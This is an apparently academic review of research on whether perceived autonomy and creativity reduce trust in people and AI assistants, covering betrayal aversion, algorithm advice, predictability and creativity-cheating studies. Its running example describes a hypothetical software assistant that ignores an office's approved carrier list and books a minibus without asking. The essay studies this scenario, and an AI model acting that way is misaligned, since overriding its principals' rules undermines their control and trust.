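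Goodwill and commitments can only guide an agent that could have acted otherwise. Similarly, according to INSEAD Knowledge, nobody needs to trust a person who has no choice about how to act. So if Baier or Hawley is right, autonomy makes both trust and distrust possible, but distrust also requires something else, such as a sign of ill will or a broken commitment.

This argument relies on a definition of trust, so it cannot refute the autonomy-creativity principle, which is only that autonomous and creative agents *tend* to be untrustworthy. Autonomy could be necessary for both trust and distrust and still lead to distrust more often.

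Everett and colleagues replied to such philosophers that people find it natural to say they trust an AI. Viehoff (2023) gives examples of people talking the same way about everyday technology, such as trusting Google Maps to find the fastest route, not trusting a vacuum robot to clean the flat properly, and wondering whether to trust a phone battery during a run. But a battery makes no choices, so "trust" there probably just means reliance, which supports the philosophers' side. Better evidence of trust in machines would be that people react to a machine's failure as they react to a betrayal, and experimenters can test for that.

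### Three effects of perceived agency

In *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, Vanneste and Puranam (2024) theorise how perceived agency affects trust in AI. Perceived agency is the degree to which people see a machine as thinking, planning and acting, so it is broader than perceived autonomy. In an earlier working paper, they note that research on trust between people assumes that the trusted party has agency, while research on older technology tends to use the term "confidence" instead of "trust". People usually see modern AI as having more agency than older technology but less than a person. Vanneste and Puranam argue that increasing this perceived agency has three effects.

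A machine that seems to think and plan also seems better at its job, and its designer seems more competent too. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, perceived agency raises perceived ability, which raises trust.

When people see a machine as having agency, they also pay more attention to its trustworthiness and less to its maker's. INSEAD Knowledge compares such a machine to a puppet whose strings are harder to notice the livelier it is. This shift in attention can raise or lower trust, depending on whether people think better of the machine or of its maker. The shift fits Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping's finding that trust in the maker carries over less to an autonomous system.

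Finally, being let down hurts more when an agent seems to have chosen to do it than when a tool is faulty. People who anticipate this pain of betrayal will be more reluctant to trust an agent they see as self-directed.

A simple formula shows how the effects combine. It is a simplification of the theory, and the numbers are invented:

trust = *w* × *M* + (1 − *w*) × *D* − *C*

Here *M* is how trustworthy the machine seems, *D* is how trustworthy its designer seems, *w* is the weight people put on the machine, and *C* is the expected pain of betrayal. Suppose a plain booking program has *M* = 4, *D* = 5.5, *w* = 0.2 and *C* = 0.1, which gives a trust score of 5.1. A chattier version that seems to make its own plans has the same designer, but *M* = 5.5 and *w* = 0.7. Trust rises to 5.3 if *C* increases only to 0.2, but falls to 4.6 if *C* increases to 0.9, even though people think the new version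 is more capable.

So the theory predicts that giving a machine a name, a voice and apparent plans can either raise or lower trust. Because either result fits, the theory is hard to refute unless someone measures the three effects separately. Vanneste and Puranam derived propositions for others to test and did not run an experiment.

Killoran, Park and Kietzmann (2024) presented their critique, *Delineation of Reasoning, Intentional Disclosure, and the Potential for Harm*, as an extension of the theory, and Vanneste and Puranam (2024) replied in *Trust and Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The three topics in the critique's title seem to matter separately from agency. An assistant that discloses why it hired a minibus may seem no more agentic than one that doesn't, but it gives the manager more to judge it by. The potential for harm should also affect *C* directly, since a betrayal by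 software with the company card does more harm than one by software that only suggests trains.

### How much people mind being betrayed

The idea that betrayal carries an extra cost comes from experiments on people. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, offered students in Boston a choice between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. They didn't reveal the odds. Instead, they asked each student for the lowest chance of getting $15 at which he or she would take the gamble. Someone who cares only about average winnings should name the chance *p* at which the two options are worth the same:

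15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 10, so *p* = 2/7, or about 29 per cent

The gamble worked differently in each of three versions. In the trust game, a second player chose whether to split the money evenly, at $15 each, or take $22 and leave the first player with $8. In another, a random draw decided between the same two splits, and the second player still received their share. In the last, there was a random draw and no second player.

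| What decides the outcome | Second player paid? | Number deciding | Average minimum chance of $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | No | 25 | 37% |
| Random draw | Yes | 29 | 32% |
| Second player's choice | Yes | 31 | 54% |

Students demanded much better odds when a person decided the outcome than when it was random, though the amounts were identical. The small difference between the two random versions suggests that the students weren't simply bothered by somebody else getting more money.

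A later version of the model gives an estimate of how much betrayal worsens a bad outcome. It values the bad outcome at 0 and the good outcome at 1, and betrayal lowers the bad outcome to −*b*. If *s* is the minimum chance of the good outcome that people accept from a random draw, and *t* is the minimum they accept from a person, then *t* = (*s* + *b*) / (1 + *b*). With averages of 0.32 for *s* and 0.54 for *t*, *b* is 0.22 / 0.46, or about 0.48. The good outcome paid $7 more than the bad one, so for someone who values each dollar equally, being betrayed was about as bad as losing another $3.35.

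Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge possible explanations other than betrayal. Students might have disliked giving up control, having to judge a stranger's character, or depending on someone's kindness. They favour betrayal partly because employers in other experiments paid to punish workers who had exploited their trust, which a dislike of losing control would not explain. The distinction matters for machines because people give up control to a self-directed assistant whether or not they think it capable of betrayal.

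Later results are mixed. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) ran the experiment in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey and combined the results with the original American data. Across the six countries, people on average required a chance of a good outcome 15 percentage points higher when it depended on a person than when it depended on a random draw. The gap was largest in Oman, at 25 points. It was 8 points in Brazil and 9 in China, neither statistically significant, and the 11-point gap in Switzerland was significant only by a looser standard than usual.

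Aimone and Houser (2012), in *What you don't know won't hurt you*, used a different design to isolate the emotional effect of betrayal. They kept the probability of betrayal the same and varied whether people could find out they had been betrayed. People invested about a third less when they could find out.

But Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, found no betrayal aversion in two laboratory studies with 841 participants. They matched the trust game and the lottery on how likely people thought they were to win, and people risked money *more* readily on a person than on the lottery. They attribute this to people's unease about signalling distrust to someone's face. If so, perceived agency could make people more willing to act as if they trust a machine, because turning down a machine feels ruder when it seems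 to be an agent.

*Decomposing Trust* (Engelmann, Friedrichsen and colleagues, 2023) may help explain why the results differ. The researchers removed possible influences on trust one at a time and found that a key driver was whether people believed the other player would reciprocate. Betrayal aversion and the other influences mattered only when those beliefs were optimistic enough. Someone who already expects a machine to fail them would therefore avoid it even without betrayal aversion.

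### Whether a machine can betray anyone

Kormylo's dissertation *A Jagged Little Pill* (2023) directly tested betrayal aversion towards a machine. In each round of an investment game, 275 participants chose whether to invest by themselves or use an adviser. The adviser was a business student on a video call for some participants and an algorithm for others, but both gave advice from the same formula. After ten rounds, some participants read that the adviser would occasionally over-invest on purpose, and others read that it would occasionally make an accidental error. The table gives the share of the remaining 30 rounds in which people used the adviser.

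| Warning | Human adviser | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 40.6% |
| Accidental errors | 45.2% | 48.9% |
| Deliberate over-investment | 29.1% | 46.2% |

The warning about deliberate over-investment cut use of the human adviser by 16 percentage points but didn't reduce use of the algorithm. The later journal version, *Till Tech Do Us Part*, also reports that people showed betrayal aversion towards human advisers but not algorithms, and that avoiding the human adviser reduced their earnings by 20 per cent.

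These results suggest that people relied on the algorithm, in Baier's sense, rather than trusted it, since the prospect of a deliberate wrong didn't seem to bother them. They also fit Vanneste and Puranam's theory if people saw the algorithm as having little agency. But the theory is about what happens as a machine comes to seem more like a person, and Kormylo compared only a person with an algorithm. An assistant that chats, remembers past conversations and makes plans may be closer to the business student than to the algorithm. The difference between the two advisers is also less certain than it looks from the percentages. Kormylo estimated that the warning's effect was 21.5 points more favourable for the algorithm, but adjusting for participants' backgrounds reduced this to 17.8 points, which was not significant at the usual level.

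### Credit for intelligence and credit for feelings

If perceived agency makes a machine seem capable, people who attribute more thinking to it should take more of its advice. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) examined this with 410 American adults in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states on a scale from 1 to 100. The ratings fell into two groups. Intelligence included deciding, choosing, planning, reasoning and memory, and experience included happiness, fear and guilt. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

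The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice presented as ChatGPT's and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants, which let the researchers control it. When it conflicted with their first answer, people switched 58 per cent of the time.

People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often (*B* = 0.31), while those who credited it with more experience switched less often (*B* = −1.04). *B* is the change in the switching rate, in percentage points, per rating point. So among people who thought ChatGPT had almost no feelings, an intelligence rating ten points higher went with about three percentage points more switching.

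The far larger coefficient for experience is misleading because the model lets the two ratings interact, so each coefficient is the slope when the other rating is zero. The interaction was positive but not significant (*B* = 0.01), which suggests that credit for feelings counts less against ChatGPT among people who also think it intelligent. A conventional test also gave weaker evidence for the experience effect (*p* = 0.042) than for the intelligence effect, although a Bayesian analysis supported both.

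The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so the study can't show that they caused the switching. People who often take ChatGPT's advice might come to call it intelligent. A third factor could also affect both beliefs and switching. For example, heavier users of companion apps such as Replika rated ChatGPT as more conscious and took less of its advice, and some other feature of those users might explain both. Colombatto and colleagues randomised the order of the tasks, and intelligence and experience ratings were similar whether people gave them before or after the quiz. This makes it less likely that the quiz changed people's beliefs, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations.

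The intelligence result is some indirect evidence that perceived autonomy can raise trust. Deciding and planning were only two of the ten items, and others, such as knowledge and memory, are more obviously useful in a geography quiz. The quiz also gave ChatGPT no reason to mislead anyone, so it couldn't show whether people feared betrayal. Someone might welcome a machine's planning when it is recalling populations but worry about it when the machine is spending money.

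The study also found that people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious reported more trust in its advice in general (*r* = 0.25), but took slightly less of its advice in the quiz (*r* = −0.10).

### Unpredictability as the real cause

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may take less advice from an AI with feelings because they expect it to be volatile or unpredictable. Unpredictability could also explain reactions to autonomy, if people object to not knowing what an agent will choose rather than to its choosing for itself. It is also close to the theorem's notion of creativity, which requires an agent to surprise others.

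According to INSEAD Knowledge, people are more likely to see intention and free will in a machine when its behaviour is hard to predict. Unpredictability might therefore make a machine seem autonomous and also make people distrust it, so perceived autonomy and distrust could be correlated without either causing the other.

Studies of moral character offer some support for the idea that people trust agents they can predict. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) asked people to judge others by their answers to moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Participants saw those who refused to sacrifice one person as more trustworthy than those who would, preferred them as partners, and entrusted them with more money. A person who follows a rule against killing is easier to predict than one who weighs the outcomes each time.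 But those who refuse may also seem kinder, so the preference doesn't show that predictability is the reason.

In *The search for predictable moral partners*, Turpin and colleagues found that participants judged people who would sacrifice one person to save five as both less predictable and less moral. When the researchers made those people's actions seem predictable, participants no longer preferred those who refused to make the sacrifice. This is stronger evidence because the researchers changed predictability itself. However, the study concerned people in extreme situations, not machines doing routine tasks such as booking trains.

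People may also prefer partners who help without first working out how much they might lose by helping. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, give a theoretical reason. A partner who always checks may pull out whenever the loss would be too great, which may be exactly when others need them, while one who never checks can't be selective in this way. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, found in two experiments that people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Those who did so seemed more trustworthy to others and were in fact more trustworthy.

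The evidence on how observers react is weaker than the evidence on how people behave when watched. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated the helping experiment as part of a preregistered project with 13,073 participants. When their decision process was hidden, 78 per cent of people checked the cost of helping, compared with 69 per cent when it was visible. As before, people who helped without checking proved more trustworthy, but evidence that observers trusted them more was mixed. FORRT, which keeps an online record of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the 2016 paper, and it failed. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) made that attempt in a project that tested one central result from each of 26 papers and replicated 54 per cent of them. Because they tested only one result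 from the 2016 paper, the failure doesn't count against everything in it.

Cooperating without calculating is an awkward standard for a machine that people value for its planning. In the geography quiz, people who thought ChatGPT was better at reasoning and planning took more of its advice, because its calculations could only help them. A partner's calculations are worrying when they include whether to keep cooperating. The manager may be unsure which kind of calculation led to the minibus. The rail strike was a good excuse for ignoring the approved list, but *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a model in which observers who are unsure of someone's loyalty may demand that the person show it through a sacrifice, even if the person claims a legitimate excuse.

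At least with human partners, people seem to care whether someone chose to harm them as well as whether they can predict the outcome, so unpredictability can't be the whole explanation. Kormylo's warnings about accidental errors and about deliberate over-investment both described an adviser who would sometimes go wrong without notice, but only the second warning drove people away from the human adviser. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's students demanded better odds from a person than from a random draw, even though a random draw is about as unpredictable as anything can be.

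Suppose the Lyon manager now has two software assistants, and half of the office's trips are abroad. Both assistants choose their own routes and carriers without asking permission, so they are equally autonomous. Both do well on half of their trips. Assistant A does well on every domestic trip and botches every foreign one, while Assistant B's failures follow no pattern that anyone can find. Using the trust game's amounts, a good trip is worth 15 to the manager, a botched one 8, and a trip the manager books by hand 10.

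If the manager demands a 54 per cent chance of success, as the average student did in the trust game, Assistant B never gets a booking, because its chance is always 50 per cent. The manager then books every trip by hand, and each is worth 10. With Assistant A, the manager hands over the domestic trips and keeps the foreign ones, for an average of 12.5. The manager therefore trusts Assistant A with half the work and Assistant B with none, although the two are equally autonomous and equally successful overall. A manager who cared only about average value would give every trip to Assistant B, but would still average only 11.5. Predictability helps here only because Assistant A does some trips well.

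## Do people distrust those they see as creative?

There is little evidence that people distrust those they see as creative, mostly because hardly anyone has tested it. Researchers have instead studied how people react to creative ideas, and whether they find creative people attractive or fit to lead. No published experiment appears to have made one person seem more creative than another, kept everything else the same, and measured how honest participants thought each person was or how much money they sent each one in a trust game.

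People can judge a creative idea, the person who had it and that person's honesty differently. The Lyon manager might think the minibus a brilliant idea and the assistant a gifted problem-solver, and still distrust the assistant enough to check the receipts. Researchers who connect trust with creativity often study the reverse effect, whether trust makes people more creative, as in the work covered in *The Influence of Trust on Creativity*.

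### Creative ideas under uncertainty

In *The Bias Against Creativity*, Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010) wanted to explain why organisations that say they want creative ideas so often reject them. They proposed that people have negative associations with creativity that they don't openly acknowledge, and that uncertainty brings these out. Nobody can be sure a new idea will work, and people dislike uncertainty.

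Few people will say they dislike creativity, so the researchers used the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from reaction times. Participants sort words using two keys. In one round, words about creativity ("novel", "inventive") share a key with unpleasant words ("vomit", "poison"), while words about practicality share the other key with pleasant words ("cake", "sunshine"). In another round, the pairings swap. People who are faster when creativity shares a key with the unpleasant words get a positive score, which indicates a bias against creativity relative to practicality.

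In the first experiment, the researchers created uncertainty by telling 28 of the 73 participants that they might receive extra money through a random lottery. This group scored 0.15 on average and the rest scored −0.23 (*d* = 0.76). When asked directly, the two groups gave similar answers about creativity and practicality.

In the second experiment, 140 students wrote an essay arguing either that every problem has only one correct solution or that every problem has more than one. The one-solution essay was meant to make students less tolerant of uncertainty, and those who wrote it showed more implicit bias against creativity (*d* = 0.52). All the students then rated an idea for a running shoe that uses nanotechnology to cool the foot and prevent blisters. The one-solution group rated it as less creative than the other group did, at 5.06 out of 7 against 5.76 (*d* = 0.70). With an effect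 of that size, a random member of the other group would rate the shoe as more creative than a random member of the one-solution group about 69 per cent of the time.

These are sizeable effects, but "bias against creativity" is a strong name for them. The test compares creativity with practicality, so uncertainty may simply have made practicality more appealing. Even the one-solution group rated the shoe well above the middle of the scale, and nobody had to accept or reject it. The implicit bias also explained little of the difference in ratings. When Mueller and colleagues controlled for it, the essay's estimated effect on the ratings fell only from 0.64 to 0.56.

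Later work has found that people can be drawn away from creative options but also towards innovative ones. *Sticky tradition impedes selection of creative ideas* (2024) reports two experiments, each with 51 adults, that tracked people's hand movements as they chose between a traditional and a creative use for an object. Their hands veered towards the traditional use even when they chose the creative one. This could be habit rather than dislike, since the usual use of an object such as a spoon comes to mind without effort.

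Reis, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The innovation bias*, used a similar method with products and found the opposite in four preregistered experiments. Participants chose between a current product and a more innovative one, such as a car and a self-driving car, and their mouse movements veered towards the innovative one. Reis and colleagues suggest that an idea seems less uncertain once somebody has turned it into a product, which would fit Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo's explanation. But when participants chose between a current product and a historic one, such as a car and a carriage, their movements veered towards the historic one. So they may just have been curious about the less ordinary option, which carried no risk because their choices had no consequences.

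These experiments mostly concern one part of trust, perceived ability. Someone can doubt that a new idea will work without doubting the honesty of the person who proposed it. The Lyon manager faced a rail strike, which is when an unusual plan is most useful and, if Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo are right, when people are worst at recognising one. The manager could undervalue the minibus and think no less of the assistant's character.

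### Impressions of creative people

Mueller, Goncalo and Dishan Kamdar also studied judgements of people in *Recognizing Creative Leadership* (2011). Among employees whose jobs involved creative problem-solving, others saw less leadership potential in those who expressed more creative ideas. In an experiment, people randomly assigned to give creative answers were also rated lower on leadership potential than people assigned to give useful ones. A third study, using written scenarios, found the same effect except when participants had charismatic leaders in mind.

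The penalty therefore seems to depend on what people expect of a leader. If they expect a leader to keep a group organised and on course, someone full of unusual ideas will seem a poor fit. This is a judgement about suitability for a role, so a committee could pass over a creative colleague for head of department and still trust that colleague with money.

Creativity can also make people more appealing. In three experiments with about 290 participants, *Creating beauty* (Watkins, 2017) paired photographs of faces with short pieces of writing and asked how attractive each person was. The writing was a story about a Magritte painting in the first and third experiments and a list of uses for a car tyre in the second. In the first experiment, men scored 3.75 out of 7 when paired with creative stories and 3.08 when paired with less creative ones (*d* = 0.99). Creativity also raised men's ratings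 in the second experiment, especially for those with less attractive faces.

The results for women were less consistent. In the first two experiments, creativity lowered the ratings of women with less attractive faces. In the third, which used new photographs, it raised the ratings of less attractive women and men. Each combination of sex, looks and creativity had only two face-and-text pairs, and every participant in an experiment saw the same pairs, so one unusual face could have caused the change.

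Watkins interprets the findings as evidence that people are drawn to creative allies as well as creative romantic partners, because men and women responded in broadly similar ways whichever sex they were judging. But participants rated only attractiveness, so the study did not test whether they would lend these people money or believe what they said.

*Implicit impressions of creative people* (Katz, Mann and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people form an impression of someone as creative without deliberately judging them. In the first of four studies, a short story about a person's creativity was enough to produce such an impression. The second study showed that this impression was distinct from a generally positive one. The third showed that it helped predict how people intended to behave towards the person, even after accounting for their explicit judgements.

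The fourth study was about an inventor who had created a new sex toy. Embarrassment might stop people from openly praising the inventor, and Katz and colleagues found that the implicit measure could detect an impression of creativity that explicit ratings might miss. The study doesn't show that people suspect inventors of being dishonest, because the stigma came from the product and the impression was of creativity. Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo worried that people hide their dislike of creativity, which would make explicit ratings of creative people too high. This study suggests that the ratings can also be too low, because people might hide their admiration.

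Work on self-control offers a more indirect reason why creative people might seem less trustworthy. *In control but uninspired* (Kokkoris and Stavrova, 2024) cites earlier research showing that people with more self-control seem more trustworthy, but reports that self-control makes artists seem less creative. In the first experiment, 159 students read about a painter named Robin and saw one of his supposed works. Robin was described either as having iron self-discipline and almost always resisting temptation, or as having weak self-discipline, never saying no to temptation and possibly saying inappropriate things.

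Five preregistered experiments covering painting, poetry, music and screenwriting found that people saw disciplined artists as less creative. A disciplined painter called Robin scored 4.17 out of 7 for creativity and an undisciplined one scored 4.84 (*d* = 0.74), although the painting was the same. The difference was a little smaller when Robin was a poet (*d* = 0.58). This seems to be because people think creativity depends more on intuition than on reason. Students in a pilot study divided 100 points between the two according to how much each contributes to artistic creativity, and gave intuition 76 on average.

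If self-control makes people look more trustworthy and artists look less creative, perceived creativity and perceived trustworthiness could be negatively correlated even if nobody thinks creative people are dishonest. When two things are related only through a third, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with the third. The difference in the painter experiment corresponds to a correlation of about −0.35 between self-control and perceived creativity. Suppose that self-control has a correlation of 0.35 with perceived trustworthiness, which is an invented figure. Then

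*r* (creativity, trustworthiness) = −0.35 × 0.35 ≈ −0.12

A researcher who found that correlation in a survey might conclude that creativity looks untrustworthy, when people were reacting to signs of weak self-control. The true correlation could be closer to zero, because Kokkoris and Stavrova also cite evidence that people with a lot of self-control seem robotic and lacking in warmth, which might make them seem less benevolent. The pattern may also not extend beyond the arts, since people may well expect a creative engineer to be disciplined.

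### Judgements of honesty

The closest to a direct test is research on creative wrongdoing. *Creativity in unethical behavior attenuates condemnation and breeds social contagion* (Wiltermuth, Vincent and Gino, 2017) reports, from six studies, that people judged creative forms of unethical behaviour less harshly than uncreative forms, especially when the behaviour did little direct harm. They also punished the creative forms less severely and were more likely to copy them. The paper suggests, for example, that an ingenious jewellery heist may seem less wrong than a smash-and-grab that takes the same jewels.

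They explain this by suggesting that people admire creativity, and that this admiration leads them to judge the act and the person more favourably. They also considered reasons to expect otherwise. An elaborate scheme takes more effort than a crude one, so it might suggest a stronger intention to do wrong. People also tend to give more weight to someone's morality than to their competence, so cleverness might not have helped.

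The results count against the idea that creativity makes people look morally worse, but they don't show whether people trust creative individuals less. Participants already knew that someone had behaved badly and were judging how badly, whereas deciding whether to trust someone requires predicting what they will do. A jeweller could admire an ingenious thief more than a crude one and still be more anxious to keep the ingenious one out of the shop.

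That anxiety would be reasonable even if creative people were no more willing to steal. The loss to expect from trusting someone depends on both their willingness to cheat and their ability to get away with it:

expected loss = chance they are willing × chance they succeed × amount at stake

Suppose a manager thinks any assistant has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to pad a bill by €1,000. If an unimaginative assistant who tried it would succeed 20 per cent of the time and a creative one 60 per cent of the time, the expected losses are €20 and €60. The manager has more to fear from the creative assistant, even though he thinks both are equally honest. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model, ability usually raises trust, but here it lowers trust because it is an ability to cheat. None of these studies tests whether people reason this way.

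The evidence from Wiltermuth, Vincent and Gino also needs some care because of who collected it. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct in other papers. Gino denies the misconduct. In the Many Co-Authors project, Gino's co-authors record who handled the data for their joint work. The project's entry *Creativity In Unethical Behavior Attenuates Condemnation And Breeds Social Contagion* states that Gino ran Study 1 and gathered the written responses for Study 4, and that the co-authors collected the data for the other four studies. Wiltermuth reports not having the data needed to reproduce Studies 1 and 4. This doesn't show that either study is flawed, but the other four are a safer basis for the conclusion.

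There is little else about honesty. *Does creative thinking contribute to the academic integrity of education students?* mentions a "common perception" that creative thinkers have more academic integrity, but cites no survey of what people believe. People may be wary of creativity mainly in jobs where they want someone to follow the rules. "Creative accounting" means misleading accounting, for example, but nobody means "creative cooking" as an insult. Whether creative people actually cheat more is a separate question.

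### Creative machines

Experiments on creative machines mostly measure what people think of the output. In *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed non-expert readers poems by well-known poets and poems a language model had written in those poets' styles. Readers were slightly worse than chance at telling which were which. They rated the machine's poems higher overall, but rated poems lower when told that a machine had written them.

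So people can like what a machine writes but rate it lower once they know a machine wrote it. This should not be called distrust, because a reader risks very little on a poem. The lower ratings might reflect a belief that poetry should express somebody's experience, or a feeling that machines are intruding on something human. Gamez-Djokic, Waytz and Kouchaki (2025) found in *Poets over quants* that threats from automation and AI increase the value people place on creativity. If people value creativity more because machines threaten other human skills, a machine that also seems creative may be particularly unwelcome. That reaction would be closer to the threat to human distinctiveness that Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck measured than to distrust.

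Some experiments measure trust in the person who used the machine rather than in the machine. In 13 experiments reported in *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI for their work were trusted less than people who didn't disclose it. A client who learns that a designer used an image generator may trust the designer less without having any view on whether the generator is trustworthy. The finding also covers AI use in general, so it doesn't show that the machine's creativity caused the loss of trust.

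Trust also depends on the task. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found that people trusted and relied on algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as giving dating advice, than for tasks that seemed objective. Creative work usually seems subjective, so we might expect people to trust machines less with a short story than with a sum. This is probably because people think machines lack the abilities that subjective tasks need. If so, they would distrust a machine with creative work because it doesn't seem creative enough, which is almost the reverse of what the autonomy-creativity principle suggests.

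A better test would keep the task the same and vary how creative the machine seems. The effect on trust may well differ between tasks. No one would want an original answer in Colombatto, Birch and Fleming's population quiz, so people who thought a system tended to invent things should trust it less there, but they might trust it more to name a new café. An experimenter who tested only one of these tasks could conclude that creativity lowers trust in machines or that it raises it, depending on the task chosen.

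Asking about reliability and honesty separately would also help, since people may think an inventive system makes mistakes without believing it means to mislead them.

### Telling creativity apart from independence

Even a good experiment on perceived creativity could end up measuring perceived independence, because people tend to associate the two. Proudfoot, Kay and Koval (2015), in *A Gender Bias in the Attribution of Creativity*, write that creative people are commonly seen as independent, daring and rebellious. Their concern was that people also associate these qualities more with men than with women, and so may underrate women's creativity.

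In one of their studies, 80 adults rated how important various traits are to creativity. When creativity was described as thinking "outside the box", stereotypically masculine traits such as risk-taking averaged 7.22 out of 9, compared with 5.10 for stereotypically feminine ones such as cooperation. The gap was smaller, at 6.26 against 4.85, when creativity was described as "connecting the dots" between existing ideas.

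Another study, with 125 adults, varied one of these traits directly. Participants read a manager's plan for growth, and some also read a sentence describing the plan as risky. When the manager was a man, the risky plan made him seem more agentic, which in turn made him seem more creative and more deserving of a bonus or promotion. When the manager was a woman, calling the plan risky changed none of these ratings. "Agentic" in this research means qualities such as assertiveness and independence, so it is closer to perceived autonomy than to perceived agency in Vanneste and Puranam's sense.

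The result suggests that signs of boldness can make people, or at least men, seem creative. It doesn't show that creativity makes a person seem independent, although the general stereotype makes that likely. Participants in Proudfoot and colleagues' study also thought the bold male manager deserved a reward, which is hard to reconcile with widespread distrust of people who seem both independent and creative. But people can think someone deserves a reward without trusting him, and a plan can be risky without breaking anyone's rules.

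This overlap makes surveys hard to interpret. Suppose that researchers ask people how creative, how independent and how trustworthy their colleagues are, and then estimate the separate effect of creativity on trust. If ratings of creativity and independence have a correlation *r*, the sample has to be larger than it would be if they were unrelated, by a factor of

1 / (1 − *r*²)

With a correlation of 0.7, the researchers need about twice as many people for the same precision, and with a correlation of 0.9, more than five times as many. Even a huge sample wouldn't remove the influence of anything they didn't measure, such as self-control.

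An experiment can avoid much of this problem by varying creativity and independence separately. Four versions of the Lyon story would do it:

| | Asks the manager first | Acts without asking |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary solution** | Suggests a coach that the office has used before | Books that coach |
| **Creative solution** | Suggests the minibus | Books the minibus |

The cost, the result and the rule about approved carriers should be the same in every version, or people may react to those instead. The researchers would also have to check that the creative suggestion didn't make the assistant seem more independent. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues had a similar problem when describing their fictional assistant only as sentient made it seem more autonomous. Surprise is harder to separate from creativity, because a creative solution is usually less expected than an ordinary one, but it would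 help to tell every participant in advance that the assistant often finds unusual routes.

No published experiment appears to have crossed perceived autonomy with perceived creativity and measured trust in either people or machines. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues crossed autonomy with sentience, and Proudfoot, Kay and Koval crossed a risky plan with the manager's gender. The idea that people find the combination of autonomy and creativity untrustworthy is therefore untested.

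Autonomy and creativity together could reduce trust even if neither does much harm by itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that average trust out of 7 is 5.0 for an assistant who suggests the coach and 5.2 for one who suggests the minibus, but 4.8 for one who books the coach without asking and 4.1 for one who books the minibus without asking. Creativity then raises trust by 0.2 when the assistant asks first and lowers it by 0.7 when the assistant doesn't. The interaction is the difference between these effects, −0.7 − 0.2 = −0.9. People in this example like creative suggestions but dislike finding out about creative decisions afterwards. An experiment that varied only creativity, with assistants who always asked first, would have shown that creativity slightly increases trust.

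Detecting an interaction takes a large sample. With four groups of equal size, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of either quality's average effect, so measuring it equally precisely takes four times as many people. Researchers would need about 500 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction of half a standard deviation. They would need about 1,000 to test for it separately in a junior colleague and a software assistant, and considerably more to find out whether it differs between the two.

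## Are creative people in fact less honest?

Creative people are probably not much less honest than others, and may not be less honest at all. Early experiments found a strong link between creativity and cheating. Larger experiments have since found no effect, or small effects whose direction depends on how researchers measure creativity.

The question matters because Bringsjord and Govindarajulu rely on research into it when they say that their principle is true of people. Ariely's book draws on his experiments with Francesca Gino, which concern actual trustworthiness, mainly integrity. If creative people do cheat more, others might trust them too much, because people tend to condemn creative wrongdoing less harshly.

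### The original studies

In *The Dark Side of Creativity*, Gino and Ariely (2012) first surveyed 99 employees of an advertising agency. The employees rated how likely they were to do eight questionable things, such as inflating an expense report, and said what they would do in two business dilemmas. In one, a manager can make a good profit from a toxic chemical that is cheap because a ban takes effect in a year. The employees also rated how much creativity their jobs required, and three managers did the same for each department.

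People in more creative jobs said they were more likely to behave badly. The correlations were 0.20 and 0.24 using the employees' ratings of creativity, and 0.30 and 0.46 using the managers'. But these ratings describe how much creativity a job requires, not how creative the person doing it is. The managers' ratings also covered only 17 departments, so the higher figures compare departments, which may differ in pay, pressure and habits as well as creativity.

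In Experiment 1, 97 students filled in three questionnaires about their creativity a week before coming to the laboratory. They ticked adjectives that described them, such as "inventive" and "unconventional", rated statements such as "I have a lot of creative ideas", and reported how often they had done creative things such as painting an original picture.

In the laboratory, the students had three chances to cheat. In one task, 20 dots flashed up in a square divided by a diagonal line, and students said which side had more. "More on the right" paid ten times as much as "more on the left", whether or not that was true. In another, they searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to 10, threw away their worksheets and reported their own scores. In a general knowledge quiz, they copied their answers onto a sheet that already had the correct answers faintly marked, supposedly by mistake.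 Hidden marks let the researchers match the discarded papers to the scores.

The table gives the correlation between each questionnaire and the amount of cheating.

| | Adjectives | Thinking style | Creative activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number grids | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Quiz | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Dots | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

All nine correlations are statistically significant. When Gino and Ariely combined the questionnaires into one score and the tasks into another, and controlled for intelligence, the link between creativity and cheating was 0.51, which can be read much like a correlation. That is large by Cohen's standards and about three times the median effect that Schäfer and Schwarz found in preregistered research. Intelligence had almost no link with cheating.

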